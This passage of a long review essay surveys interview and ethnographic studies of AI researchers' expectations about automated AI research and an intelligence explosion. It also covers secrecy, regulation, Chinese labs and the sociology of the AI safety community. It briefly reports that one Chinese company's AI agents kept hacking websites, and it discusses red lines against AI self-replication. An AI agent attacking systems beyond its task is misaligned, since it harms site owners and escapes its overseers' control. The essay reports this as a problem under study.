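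The five researchers in the Forethought study had also named computing power as the main bottleneck. Leibowich and colleagues asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee of their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would keep growing as it had in recent years. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times faster. Their estimates are far below 900 mostly because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run, such as a week on a thousand chips.

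The researchers' individual guesses were rough and varied widely. One thought that three years of progress would take two years, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Another thought that 60 years of progress would take three. They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster, perhaps because the easy discoveries would soon run out. Another expected the speed-up to grow, with three years' worth taking one year and ten years' worth taking one or two.

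Forethought warns that the interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks and probably represent people who expect fast progress. The thought experiment could instead lead to underestimates, because the copies were exactly as capable as the employees they replaced. The estimates therefore largely leave out recursive improvement, in which each generation is more capable than the last.

It is still unclear whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion, because nobody knows how large useful experiments must be. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone would not cause an explosion. The obstacle is much weaker if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues are more confident about diminishing returns. They use a number, *r*,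 to compare the growth of the AI research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. The estimates they cite for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 but are very uncertain.

Fifteen of Field's participants, both sceptics and believers, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Many spoke of "creativity" or "research taste". But two said that AI can already produce any number of ideas, and that the hard part is knowing which ones are good. A doctoral student said training might not fix this, because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model tends to learn what is typical of its data. Even experts with decades of experience often can't pick out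 the valuable ideas in advance, so it is hard to know what to train the model on.

Owen's eight participants had made a similar distinction a year earlier. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) found that planning and forming hypotheses took researchers relatively little time but mattered a great deal, whereas coding and debugging took much longer. All eight expected AI to take over engineering first. Two thought that within five years AI agents would turn a plain-language description into a finished experiment, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. The other four had expectations in between.

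Their objections were often practical. One participant asked how you would know, if an agent reported that a new model design didn't work, whether the design was bad or the agent had made a mistake. If a researcher has to go through the code to find out, the agent may not have saved much time. Another participant thought that writing the code yourself was part of understanding an original experiment, because you see every decision and can come back to it when something goes wrong.

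In Field's interviews, 12 of the 21 participants who took a clear position expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. This doesn't necessarily mean that such expectations had risen since Owen's study, because the two studies used different samples and questions. Doubts about AI's creativity also didn't always go with long timelines. The doctoral student who doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to find ways, within one or two years, to make a model's initial training much more efficient.

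### Risk, secrecy and regulation

Twenty of the 25 participants called research automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 transcripts, Field found the worry that it would make every other risk worse by bringing dangerous abilities sooner. The interviewer had prompted this to some extent by asking whether research automation might amplify other risks. Field also found, in 17 transcripts, the worry that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

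Sixteen transcripts also contain doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have expressed such doubts and still ranked research automation among the most serious risks. The two views can be consistent, because even if AI progress only doubled in speed and then levelled off, a regulator who needs three years to write a rule would struggle to keep up.

Concentration of power came up in six transcripts, as the fear that whoever automates research first will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The abstract lists this among the concerns participants raised most often, but the counts in the body of the paper don't support that. The loss of jobs or human relevance also came up in six transcripts.

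The figures on secrecy are harder to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the body of the paper, Field and colleagues count 20 participants who clearly addressed the question. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave a mixed answer.

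Both numbers could be right if they count different things. One participant expected labs to keep their best model and sell a cheaper one trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Someone with that view could count as mixed in the body of the paper, even though they expect the public to have no access to the most capable systems. Adding the six mixed answers to the ten makes 16, and one more could have come from the five people without a clear position. Field's later essay partly supports this reading. It repeats the figures of 50% and 20% but also describes "most" of the 20 as expecting AI to disappear increasingly behind closed doors, which is true only if some mixed answers count.

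Seventeen participants described the path from coding to research, and institutions falling behind came up in seventeen transcripts, so the number may also have been put in the wrong sentence by mistake. The version in the body is safer to quote because it comes with a breakdown.

Participants' reasons were mostly economic. In 12 transcripts, the argument for secrecy is that a lab would be foolish to give its competitors a tool for catching up, and in ten it is that computing power used to serve customers can't be used for research. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Money is also an argument against secrecy in ten transcripts. The startup founder thought that outsiders exaggerate the chance of secrecy, since labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing sales. In seven transcripts,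 participants said that the government might force a lab to open up, and one lab researcher imagined an FBI raid.

Field also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One example, from a declaration made at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants were split, and even supporters saw problems. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that concrete limits don't closely match the danger they are meant to catch. For example, a government could ban any model that scores above 90% on a certain research test. Violations would be easy to identify, but a dangerous model might score 85% and a harmless one 95%. A vaguer ban on "autonomous self-improvement" fits the danger better but is very hard to enforce. Others worried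 that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help.

Many of the doubters preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how far a company has automated its research and which models it uses internally. The reported level of support again varies by source. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. According to the abstract, "almost all" favoured transparency, and Field's essay describes universal agreement that visibility is needed. These claims are compatible, since a person can favour both reporting rules and red lines, but only the preference for transparency over fixed limits is given with a count.

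### Why company and university researchers disagree

Most of the frontier-lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to research automation through steady improvement. The academics' views varied more, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. All the frontier-lab researchers said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and some said that their leaders encouraged it. Academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

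One exception was a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. This professor described AI research as a huge search through possible settings for a model, which a computer with enough power could carry out. Another exception, the participant who complained about all-or-nothing thinking, worked at a frontier lab.

Participants gave four explanations for the divide. The first is direct experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and how the arguments that it would stop there turned out to be false. The second is selection, since believers leave universities to join the labs. The third is money, because labs answer to investors and gain from exaggerating. The fourth is academic culture. AI has a long history of broken promises, and a professor said that academics who don't criticise look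 as if they don't know enough.

The interviews can't show how much each of these contributes, but they offer some clues. Participants spoke anonymously, so they had little reason to advertise to investors. This counts against the crudest version of the commercial explanation, in which lab researchers privately doubt what their companies claim. Researchers may still slowly come to believe what their employer needs to be true. One lab researcher said that money influences academics too, because they avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

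Former lab staff should be the most useful group, because they have inside experience but no longer draw the salary. Field and colleagues describe their views on the path to automation as mixed. This proves little, because there were only four of them and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues. A better test would follow researchers from before they joined a lab until after they left. Selection would be the better explanation if they were believers before they arrived, and experience would be if they became believers there and remained so after leaving.

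Outside the interviews, the line between companies and universities is less sharp. Chan and colleagues, who call on governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, include the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Field also reports that ICLR held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. By August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace. This evidence doesn't show the average view of either group, because people choose whether to write or sign such documents. But it suggests that belief in an intelligence explosion is not limited to a few labs, and that respected academics discuss the idea.

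### China and Europe

Field's evidence on other regions is thin, and the paper calls it speculative. The professor in China said that people there didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible, or thought it was years away, and that Chinese companies wanted to use AI to make money. An unspecified number of participants with European experience, mainly of Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism there.

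More direct evidence about China comes from British and American writers and researchers who spent nine days visiting AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen in April and May 2026. One of them was Nathan Lambert, who builds language models at the American nonprofit Ai2. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert reports that far fewer researchers in China than in the United States had developed opinions about the long-term social risks of AI. Questions about these risks seemed to puzzle the researchers in China, who saw their job as building the best model.

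Kevin Xu, writing in Interconnected (2026), noticed that researchers from different labs cheerfully defined AGI in the same words, as the moment when AI "can replace me". For an AI researcher, that means automating AI research, which matches the third of Field's stages almost exactly. The visitors rarely heard the next step in the argument, that an AI able to replace its makers might go on to build something much more powerful.

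A third account of the trip, *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, appeared in China Chatbot, a newsletter of the China Media Project. Staff at Moonshot, one of the more research-minded companies, called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when they had so little computing power. They and staff at other companies did worry about more immediate problems. A developer at one company was struggling to stop its AI agents from hacking websites, and had borrowed ideas from METR.

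The travellers disagreed about the reasons for the researchers' silence. Lambert first attributed it to humility, then corrected the article and pointed to their upbringing in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. Xu thought they left such questions to the government because they couldn't influence the answer. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, argues in *Mandate of AI* (2026) that the state there decides what the future is for, and that talk of replacing oneself is safe to share with foreigners who may write it down. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI.

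If Wang is right, the visitors learned as much about what people say to guests as about what those people expect. China Chatbot warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression and that the group met only a few people at each company. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs commented under Lambert's article that rivalry between Chinese labs was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Many of the researchers were doctoral students in their mid-twenties working as long-term interns, so comparing them with senior staff in San Francisco mixes up nationality with age and rank. The accounts all come from one trip, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate visits would be.

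A later visit led to similar findings, however. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. The labs gave little attention to losing control of AI, although some Chinese safety institutions had begun to take an interest.

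Some evidence suggests that Chinese views are more varied than this. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, also by Wang, treats a speech about superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as a break with the past, because a major Chinese company was starting to offer its own grand vision of the future. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese version of the self-improvement idea, encouraged by the shortage of computing power and gaining influence among policymakers in Beijing. On this account, Chinese labs may already be doing work that people in Silicon Valley would recognise as a step towards AGI, even though the labs don't call it that. An interviewer who asked them only about "AGI" or an "intelligence explosion" could easily miss this work.

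## Ethnographic fieldwork among AI researchers

An ethnographer can compare what researchers say about AGI with what they do at meetings and parties, but social scientists have published almost no ethnography from inside frontier labs. The closest work is an unfinished dissertation, a conference paper and two non-academic projects in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some older studies of AI laboratories better show what this kind of fieldwork can find.

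### Forsythe among the builders of expert systems

In the 1980s and 1990s the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of a human specialist such as a doctor. Engineers usually interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into rules for the program.

Forsythe's article *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports that the engineers used the word "work" very selectively, regularly leaving some of what they did out of accounts of their own jobs. An engineer might, for example, spend the morning in meetings, write code from two until five, and say that she had worked for three hours. The engineers were just as selective when they studied specialists. Suppose a skin doctor always notices how ill patients look as they walk in but never thinks to mention it. An engineer who assumes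 that the doctor's work is only what the doctor can explain in an interview won't ask about it, so the program won't include it.

Engineers complained that expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", handling problems their rules covered well but failing abruptly on problems just outside them. The engineers saw this as purely technical, but Forsythe argued that it also came from their own unspoken assumptions. Her study is a valuable precedent for research on AGI because it connects something engineers took for granted with a fault in what they built. Interviews alone could hardly have produced this finding, since Forsythe had to compare what engineers said about their work with what she saw them do, and the engineers' own reliance on interviews was part of the problem.

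Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2002), a collection that colleagues assembled after her death in 1997, includes a critical response by James Fleck and her reply. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course at MIT, Roy objects that she focused too narrowly on the engineers. Any format for storing knowledge in a program commits the builder to assumptions about what exists and how to reason about it. An engineer could therefore have a rich idea of knowledge and still build a program that represents it poorly, because the format allows nothing better. Fieldwork can help show whether a program's limits come from the engineer's ideas or from the format. Engineers who know what their format leaves out will probably complain about it in casual conversation, while those who accept its assumptions won't notice that anything is missing.

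Forsythe's position was also unusual because she was working in her parents' field, as she notes in the title of one of her essays. In the AI laboratory, she depended on the goodwill of people with more power than she had, whereas anthropologists had traditionally studied people with less power than themselves.

Later fieldwork also took place mostly at universities. In a 2015 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Hoffman examined how members of two academic AI laboratories handled the tension between trying to understand intelligence and build useful technology. By then, companies were starting to take over the most ambitious AI research.

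### Kaplan in the San Francisco Bay Area

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, is doing the nearest present-day equivalent of Forsythe's research, among people who build generative AI. The Wenner-Gren Foundation approved a fieldwork grant for it on 15 April 2024. In the project description, *Encoding the Future*, Kaplan (2024) asks how new technologies and their politics depend on speculation about humanity's future. Two visions of that future were spreading among AI researchers in the Bay Area, one in which humanity flourishes because of AI and another in which AI destroys civilisation. Kaplan planned to follow both through researchers' work and private lives, using interviews, media analysis and participant observation, in which the investigator joins in with what people are doing.

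Kaplan proposed to study how these futures affect people now, though critics often dismiss them as distractions from the harm AI already does. Someone who expects AI to end civilisation may think differently about having children or about what makes humans special. In the grant description, Kaplan also calls generative AI "already impactful—and harmful" and says that the research will show how ideas of the future inform its development. Kaplan wrote this before most of the evidence existed, so the claim about development is a hypothesis rather than a result.

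Kaplan's emphasis has since changed, as ethnographers' questions often do after they meet the people they study. According to the Institute for Public Knowledge's profile *Spencer Kaplan*, the dissertation now examines how developers build some of the most capable AI systems in existence, yet often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan is following how developers study and deploy these systems with techniques borrowed from the human sciences and from the management of human workers. Such techniques might include giving a model a personality test or reviewing its performance as a manager would an employee's. In another profile, Kaplan describes the subject as how San Francisco's developers express human values in computational form.

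Developers can build a model and call it incomprehensible without contradicting themselves. They choose the data and the training method, but training then sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can simply read off what those numbers do. The molecular biologists Knorr Cetina studied also kept procedures that worked without learning why. Fieldwork could show when developers call their models incomprehensible, and to whom. A developer might say it to friends at dinner and assure a customer the next morning that the model will behave as intended, and an interviewer would probably hear only one of those statements.

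Kaplan has published little about this fieldwork so far. In a profile for the Foresight Institute, Kaplan lists articles on blockchain and the Burning Man festival, along with an ethnography of Bay Area AI researchers and engineers that was still in progress in 2026. Only the Burning Man article, *Technics in the Dust*, published on the anthropology blog Platypus, comes from the AI fieldwork.

In August 2024 Kaplan went to Burning Man, a week-long event in the Nevada desert where 63,000 people build a temporary city. Many of the AI developers he had met were regulars and had urged him to come. Each camp has to arrange its own water, waste disposal and shelter, and one friend, a software engineer, had helped design a network of pumps and monitoring devices for his camp. The historian Fred Turner had argued in 2009 that the festival gives technology workers a satisfaction they rarely get from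 their jobs, because they live in what they have built. Kaplan also noticed what he calls "civilizational ambitions". The festival seemed to him like a simulation of a new civilisation, and the AI developers he knew in San Francisco talked about their work on the same scale. They expected it to reorganise society and the human species, and perhaps to take both into space.

Kaplan reports that developers take such talk seriously, though many outsiders hear it as hype. He describes them writing and debating detailed scenarios and science-fiction stories to work out what the future they imagine would be like. This is his main published finding about how AI developers picture the future. It came from spending time with them, which let him learn about things an interviewer with a list of questions about AGI would have had no reason to ask about, such as a desert festival.

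Kaplan draws only a loose connection between the festival and AI, however. He suggests that they share an ethos, which may have common roots in the Bay Area, but doesn't claim that one causes the other. Most of the essay is about the desert, and it describes no particular conversation about AGI. Some AI developers may go to the festival to rehearse a new society, but others may simply like the art, an interpretation that the festival's own census supports. In 2023, 59% of respondents said that the event had inspired them to pick up skills in art or crafts, compared with 38% for survival skills and 14% for construction or mechanical work.

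### Iranian scientists and the language of alignment

*Aligning the Self*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting in November 2026, is about a community of immigrant Iranian AI scientists in Silicon Valley. It applies the idea of alignment to the scientists rather than to AI, and examines how work on AI and talk about it change their values and feelings.

The argument centers on two fieldwork encounters in which scientists use the vocabulary of AI to work on themselves. They are dealing with feelings left behind by authoritarian religion and with the expectation, common in liberal societies, that people should keep improving themselves. In an invented example, a man who no longer believes might still feel guilty about missing prayers. He might call the guilt an objective left over from his early training and wonder whether to train it away or live with it.

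Two encounters are enough to show that some people talk like this, but the paper goes much further. It argues that talk of alignment is a liberal way of governing people, with a history that runs back to the statistical management of populations, and that the scientists' unruly feelings mark the point where this way of governing stops working. The historical claim needs historical evidence, which fieldwork in Silicon Valley can't supply. The vocabulary could also have a simpler explanation. Engineers have described themselves as machines for decades, for instance by saying that they lack the "bandwidth" for another project. To support its larger claim, the paper would have to show that the language of alignment changes how people treat themselves in a way that older jargon didn't.

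Still, an interview about AGI would almost certainly have missed the habit. AI scientists who are asked about alignment will explain a technical problem, and an ethnographer has to be there to hear them use the same words about their families or their faith. The paper concerns AI scientists in general, so it isn't direct evidence about the safety field, but it raises the possibility that ideas about future machines affect parts of researchers' lives that none of the interview studies asked about.

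### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

Berkeley is a centre of both alignment research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has brought many people into AI safety. A writer who visited in February 2023 wanted to know what people there found hard to say. The writer formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with about 30, and turned the experiences of around ten into 23 vignettes. Most of the people in the vignettes have names from Shakespeare.

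In one vignette, a newcomer called Valentine happens to meet an established professional, who invites him to an after-hours office party of a kind he hadn't known existed. Several prominent alignment researchers are there, and what they tell him may help his research. Valentine compares the experience to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next event. Hamlet, a young safety researcher, came to Berkeley for mentors and collaborators, so he avoids asking questions that might make him look stupid. Taurus has doubts about Anthropic's computing deal with Google but doesn't mention them to friends who work at Anthropic, partly because he might apply for a job there. Cleon suspects that the field favours research whose value is easy to explain over more important work, but he seldom says so because he imagines people smirking at him.

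These stories bear on how to read the interview studies. McLean collected opinions that participants were willing to have published under their own names, but many of the vignettes are about opinions that people withhold even from friends. William, for example, rejects the technological utopia that others in Berkeley seem to take for granted, but keeps quiet because he is afraid of starting a culture war. If many newcomers do the same, researchers will appear to agree about the future more than they do.

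The writer learned most of this from interviews, though, by asking people about times when they had found it difficult to voice an opinion. Being in Berkeley mainly helped the writer have the casual conversations. One reader, who had worked there for up to six weeks at a time, added an observation that did depend on being there. At almost every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the reader's own office, and more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism at any moment. The reader hadn't found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington. Disagreeing with people is risky when they are your colleagues, your friends and possibly your next employers.

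The collection has serious weaknesses as research. The writer chose some vignettes because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, but didn't say which. The writer also filled gaps in the conversations with interpretation and relied on participants to correct the drafts, which some did much more carefully than others. Since about ten people supplied all 23 stories, readers can't tell how many people shared a given complaint.

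The method is better than that of most academic studies in one respect, because the writer asked participants months after the conversations whether they still stood by what they had said. They had withdrawn or weakened their endorsement of nine vignettes and strengthened it for three. One of the withdrawn views was Cleon's suspicion of easily explained research.

### Jasmine Sun in San Francisco's AI scene

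Jasmine Sun is a journalist with a sociology degree from Stanford who worked at the publishing company Substack until 2025. She calls her approach an "anthropology of disruption" and says it involves interviewing AI researchers and "eavesdropping at SF house parties". She discussed her findings with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview recorded on 4 June 2026.

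As a personal project, Sun had been holding hour-long, off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers about their broad views on AI. Some were friends and others were strangers. She asked each what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all said they had no idea. Whether libertarian, leftist or uninterested in politics, they expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years.

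Job losses came up much less often in Field's interviews, probably because Field asked about research automation, while Sun asked people to imagine a particular teenager. Sun's finding came more from a well-chosen question than from living in San Francisco, and another interviewer could easily use the same question.

When Sun asked researchers why they were building something they expected to do so much damage, they most often said that AI would cure diseases and make goods so cheap that people could live well without working. Many also believed that somebody was bound to build AGI. They reasoned that if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, so a worried researcher might as well stay, try to make the technology safer and earn a share of the profits.

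People in the AI industry talk about a "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who has no capital when AI makes their labour worthless. Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had talked to many young workers who joined AI labs specifically because they feared ending up in it and wanted equity in an AI company while they could still get it. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early and join AI labs, and had picked dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. This is second-hand evidence about a single cohort, and very high salaries would attract doctoral students even without fear of an underclass. Sun accepts that some people would call this an ordinary liking for money, but thinks the beliefs help explain why so much talent has gone to so few companies.

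Sun also met a few influential people who didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. At a workshop, one man told her he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things after AGI. Another said on a walk he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun stresses that such views are rare.

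Qureshi wondered whether these people meant it or were just showing off. Sun agreed that the permanent underclass is largely an edgy joke and that most people don't literally believe in it. But she argued that jokes let people express things they otherwise can't, and she had seen friends and acquaintances give up independent work for jobs at labs. Living among the people she writes about helps most here. It is much easier to judge how serious a joke is after hearing it for a year in different company, and watching the people who tell it change jobs, than after hearing it once in a formal interview. The remarks about monkeys and the distant future also came up in casual conversation, and few people would repeat them to a stranger with a recorder.

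Readers can do little to check any of this. The conversations were off the record, and Sun hasn't said how many there were, so "almost everyone" could mean nine people out of ten or 45 out of 50. She does give a figure for her *New York Times* essay about the underclass. According to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*, it took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews, but these included economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers. The essay's opening claim, that most people she knows in AI think the median person is "screwed", describes her acquaintances, who may well be more anxious or more talkative than other researchers. No outside editor oversees her newsletter, whereas a social scientist would at least have to report how they found participants and sorted their answers.

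Sun was also on the 2026 trip to Chinese AI companies. The researchers she knew in San Francisco sounded far gloomier about being replaced than the ones she met on the trip, but the San Francisco researchers were talking privately, often to somebody they knew. Sun would have needed to spend months among Chinese researchers to make a fair comparison.

### Inside the laboratory

*Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) gives some idea of what outsiders to a robotics laboratory miss. One team's humanoid robot had failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. Late one night it finally succeeded, with a jittery, hesitant movement. The team leader shouted "This is the future!" and everybody cheered, and the success later took up one second of a demonstration video.

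People who watch the video of the robot opening bottles may reasonably expect to have such a robot in their kitchen before long. The engineers knew how many attempts it took, yet they too treated one shaky success as a glimpse of a world full of capable robots. An interviewer who arrived the following week would probably have heard about that world rather than the months of failure. Miller could watch the expectation form and see which facts were left out. An ethnographer at a frontier lab might similarly follow a test score from the first disappointing runs to the launch announcement.

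Researchers have done fieldwork inside teams that work with language models, though not inside those at the frontier. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent 12 weeks as a member of a team building an educational tool. The researcher could watch developers and teaching experts decide what counted as a good answer from the model and hear the reasons they gave each other. But a team building such a tool has little need to settle when AGI will arrive.

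At OpenAI or Anthropic, expectations about when AGI will arrive could affect who gets computing power, or whether a team starts a five-year project. Outsiders can follow some of the safety community's arguments online, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography of the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. A lab's planning meetings are much harder to enter. An ethnographer who sat in on them for a year could record whether managers who expect AGI within three years turn down five-year projects.

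## How the AI safety field was built

Much of what the AI safety field does is public, including its forums, job boards and contests. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) covers this public side. It was written by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet-studies journal First Monday. Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge a research field through funding, training, career advice and events. The paper examines how this work created the AI safety community and keeps it going.

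The paper's abstract and introduction describe an analysis of four "core sites" and a first map of the community. They mention neither interviews nor time spent among its members, so later work uses the term loosely when it cites the paper as an ethnography. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that the team started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and also looked early on at the job boards of 80,000 Hours. Ahmed had been meeting people in the community for years as a doctoral student at Berkeley and has interviewed some of them, but she describes the team's interviews about alignment as a separate study.

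### Several movements, one community

Ahmed and colleagues argue that three overlapping groups have become one community: effective altruists, existential risk researchers, and longtermists, who hold that people who may live centuries from now should count heavily in today's decisions.

If most of the people who will ever live haven't been born yet, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of those alive at the time. Someone who also thinks advanced AI is the most likely cause of extinction may conclude that preventing an AI-caused extinction does more good than almost anything else.

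Ahmed and colleagues call the merged group the "AI safety epistemic community". They borrow a definition of an epistemic community as a group whose members share clearly defined values and ways of producing knowledge. They look for these in four places: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

### From a belief to a career, a number, a paper and a prize

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online debates about humanity's future and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her free time reading papers on the AI safety community's forums. Eventually she realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also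 changing how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues say this is roughly a real path, though an invented example can't show how many people have taken it.

Career advisers like 80,000 Hours suggest that such a student compare problems by how important they are, how much progress people can make on them and how neglected they are. Suppose the student guesses that 5,000 more safety researchers would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, each of those researchers would save 16,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. Few ordinary jobs save that many. The student can reach this result without thinking extinction is likely, but it depends entirely on the one-point reduction, which she guessed.

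The argument from neglect also gets weaker as more people accept it. Ahmed told Overthink that AI safety is no longer neglected and asked what the community will do with its power. Many field-builders still want it to grow. Oliver Z, writing for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said its goal was a world where most machine-learning researchers know the arguments about AI risk and a significant proportion work on the problem. *Now what?*, an insider's post on the forum LessWrong, makes fun of the reasoning that anyone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact, which would leave nobody to do the research if everybody followed it.

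*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described forecasts of AI capabilities as a common feature of safety research. Ahmed says that the community now has its own polling organisations, which produce statistics on how many people expect AI to kill everyone and pass them on to journalists and policymakers. US Senator Chuck Schumer tried to get everyone at a forum on AI to give their P(doom), according to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

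A number is easier to repeat than the reasoning behind it, and a senator who hears "10%" can't tell whether it came from a detailed model or a hunch. But if someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, anyone can later hold that person accountable for the forecast, which they can't do with a vague warning.

Expectations also affect how researchers publish. Ahmed describes people posting work on forums without peer review and quickly building on each other's posts because the subject feels so urgent. A three-month review takes up an eighth of the remaining time for somebody who expects AGI in two years, but less than 1% for somebody who expects it in 30. Ahmed also noticed modest engineering work presented as part of a plan to save the world. Her example is watermarking, which would let people detect text written by ChatGPT. She thinks this is useful, but wonders why ordinary work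 on a company's product needs to be presented as heroic.

The Future Fund made its beliefs about AI the subject of a prize competition, which Beckstead and colleagues (2022) announced in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. For three months, the fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of expert forecasters would find informative. Sceptics could enter, so the fund was offering to pay for objections to its own views. But it chose the subject, and a sociologist who thought its questions were the wrong ones would have had little to submit.

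FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead warned entrants that they would probably never be paid. He suggested they save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) argues that funders should sometimes pay for safety research after it succeeds, because it is so hard to tell beforehand who will make progress.

### How far the movements merged

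People inside and outside the field tell a similar history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says effective altruism heavily influenced its direction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety undervalues founders*, credits effective altruism and rationalism, the movement around Yudkowsky's writings, with popularising the subject. The same people also appear in several roles. William MacAskill, whose books are standard reading for effective altruists and longtermists, helped announce the Worldview Prize.

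The overlap is easy to find partly because Ahmed's team started from grants made by the Future Fund. The fund existed to support effective altruist and longtermist causes, so its grants lead to people with ties to those movements. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, instead reviewed peer-reviewed safety research and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They acknowledge that this excludes a significant part of the field. The two papers leave readers with very different ideas of who works on AI safety.

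Some people also took the grants or joined the community without sharing all the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to get out of a semester's teaching and saw them as grants like any other. For years she had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. These people belong to the community if membership means sharing funders, forums and parties, but the paper's definition also requires shared values, which makes their membership doubtful.

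Members can also misjudge each other's views. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that alignment work and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, but predicted that the community as a whole would accept it. Anyone who inferred the community's values from what members say about one another would have made the same mistake.

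The collapse of FTX offers better evidence for the paper's claim that community-building and research sustain each other. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why the study would have been worth doing if the community dissolved within a year. By 2024 the community was larger than ever, which fits the claim, although it had other rich donors to rely on.

The paper argues convincingly that the institutions are connected, since the same people, books and donors turn up at all four sites. Its claim that everyone who passes through them holds the same values is less convincing.

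### Insular, or shut out?

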